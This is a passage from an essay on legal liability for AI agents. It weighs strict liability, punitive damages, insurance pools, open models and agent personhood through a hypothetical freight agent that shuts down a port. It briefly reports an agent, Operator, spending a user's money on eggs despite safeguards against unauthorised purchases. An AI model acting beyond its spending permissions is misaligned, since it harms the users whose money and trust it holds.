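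The analogy is inexact because nuclear law places liability on the company that runs the reactor, which corresponds to the deployer, while Trout places it on the company that builds the model. He argues that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. In the port example, however, the deployer's limits prevent more harm than the developer's fix. If only the developer could be liable and it couldn't insist on limits, the total cost would be €27,000. Trout's rule makes more sense for a handful of developers testing powerful models than for thousands of companies that choose their agents' permissions.

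Defining a catastrophe will also be difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes about what counts as an AI incident. By contrast, the United States has about a hundred commercial nuclear reactors, in known places and under one federal agency, and a meltdown is easy to recognize. A €5 million shutdown would surely fall below the threshold for a catastrophe.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a different way to deal with losses that no company could pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* sets out his view that the law should treat frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which carry strict liability in American law. A developer has no financial reason to care how far damage exceeds the amount that would bankrupt it. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much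 worse. If a €5 million break-in had a 1% chance of becoming a €10 billion disaster, punitive damages of €100 million would make the developer pay for that risk while it still could. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* adds that he would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

The 1% would be hard to establish, because a court would have to estimate how likely a disaster was after it didn't happen, and a tenfold error would turn €100 million into €10 million or €1 billion. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change substantially for Weil's proposal to cover careful developers.

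### What the port example leaves out

The example assumes that everybody knows the risk is 1%. If it were 0.3%, a company that had taken one precaution would not find the other worth adding. A hundred companies running the agent for a year would suffer one break-in on average at 1%, and about one every three years at 0.3%. The developer would have replaced the model before anyone could tell which figure was right. Strict liability works better than negligence when the risk is unknown, because the court doesn't have to know it. The companies still have to guess the risk, and they may guess too low.

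It also assumes that agents fail independently of one another. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent. If their accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about ten a year, costing €50 million, and set premiums to match. If a single fault in the model causes all 1,000 accidents at once, the insurer has on average 99 years without a claim and then owes €5 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says that insurers can't afford one AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The risk of simultaneous losses is the strongest reason for a layered scheme like the nuclear one. One industry proposal would have about $500 million of private cover at the bottom and a shared pool in the low tens of billions above it.

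Strict liability would cost small deployers more than the example suggests. An insurer might spend €3,000 inspecting an agent, whether it belongs to a port or a company with two lorries. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability without a practical way to manage and insure the risk would discourage companies from using agents. Developers could buy one policy for all their customers, which would spread the inspection cost and suit agents that come with fixed limits.

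Liability is harder to divide for open models, because a developer that publishes a model for free can't add the cost of liability to the price, see how people use the model or stop them from training its safeguards away. Strict liability for every later use would probably end most free releases, including harmless ones. But if only deployers are liable, some victims are left with a company that can't pay damages and no one else to sue. A sensible compromise would treat whoever turns an open model into a working agent and sells it as the developer, though this doesn't help when the deployer built the agent itself.

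Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave the public worse off even if it reduced accidents. Many injured people already have health insurance, and if companies must insure the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, one of them through higher prices. This argument is strong for physical injuries in a country with good health insurance. It is weaker for the port, because few hauliers insure themselves against harm from someone else's software. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) comes closer to the right answer by proposing strict liability for only some AI harms and compulsory insurance for only some uses.

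### Agents with money of their own

Some scholars would hold the agent itself liable for the harm. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for limited legal personhood, under which agents could make contracts and bear responsibility for their conduct. Weinstock similarly suggests that the law could treat "wolves", agents with no human behind them, like corporations, with industry-funded insurance or a government fund to pay their victims.

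However, an agent needs something to lose. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes giving agents their own cryptocurrency wallets. When one agent hires another, a program would hold the payment until it received proof of the work. Agents could also pledge their reputations, so that a default would damage their records. This could work well for small deals between agents, because the money is already in escrow and nobody has to sue.

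A reputational penalty does very little for the port, which made no deal with the agent and needs money to pay its staff. Xu also lets agents issue their own identities, so a disgraced agent might return under a new one. Requiring the agent to hold money would be better, but somebody must decide how much. If the freight company's agent were a separate legal person with €50,000, the company would risk an expected €500 a year, and its €10,000 limits would save it €400. Personhood would make a rich deployer judgment-proof. It would also give legal force to the argument that a tribunal found remarkable in the Air Canada case.

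A legal person with a compulsory €5 million stake would avoid this, but it would serve the same purpose as compulsory insurance at a higher cost. Each agent's €5 million would have to remain unused, while an insurer can cover many agents with the same capital.

The law can also hold somebody responsible without making the agent a legal person. Daniel Gervais and John Nay separate an agent's legal status from the attribution of its acts, and argue that attribution "can operate without status", in a passage quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would go a little further and give agents legal duties without personhood. They want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. Vicarious liability requires a wrongful act by the agent, and a breach of these duties could count as one, but a human or a company would still have to pay. The case for personhood is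 strongest when no person or company controls the agent, but even then compensation has to come from a fund.

### A deployer that did everything right

Suppose the freight company set its limits and the developer made its fix, but the agent shut down the port anyway. The chance of this happening was 0.1% in any year. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's shopping agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs despite having safeguards against unauthorised purchases.

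Under negligence, the port and the hauliers bear the whole €5 million. Haykel also discusses giving companies immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. This would leave the victims just as badly off, although the audits might have prevented some other accident. His remaining option is a fund that pays victims regardless of fault. It would pay them quickly, but if every company paid the same levy, none would save money by being careful.

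Hacker and Holweg's contract rules don't apply, because the port never agreed to anything. They would help the freight company if its agent had instead booked €300,000 of slots that the company didn't need. If the company had taken the precaution of using a certificate that showed a €20,000 limit, the booking would not bind it, even though the agent ignored the limit.

If the deployer alone is strictly liable, the freight company owes €5 million even though it was careful. It has only €500,000 in assets, so it goes bankrupt and the victims lose the rest. The rule for dangerous animals has the same result, since a keeper can't escape liability by proving that he locked the cage. If the developer alone is strictly liable, it pays and the freight company owes nothing.

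If both companies are liable with recourse and neither was careless, the victims can collect from either, but neither company can recover from the other for carelessness. The rule must therefore specify which company bears the loss. The earlier version left it with the deployer. Leaving it with the developer would produce the same precautions as long as the deployer can pay for the harm its own carelessness causes. The deployer would still spend €10,000 to avoid an expected bill of €25,000, and the developer would still spend €2,000 to save €5,000. A legislature can therefore assign the loss to whichever company can bear it more easily.

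The developer will usually be the party best able to spread the cost of harm. In a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of California argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and divide the cost among its customers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* extends his reasoning to most companies that train and deploy AI. A developer with 1,000 customers could cover the expected harm by adding about €5,000 a year to each customer's price. A freight company that built its agent on a free model would have no developer to do this, so it would need its own insurance policy. If an insurer would sell it one, the company would pay a little over €5,000 a year instead of risking a bill for ten times everything it owns.
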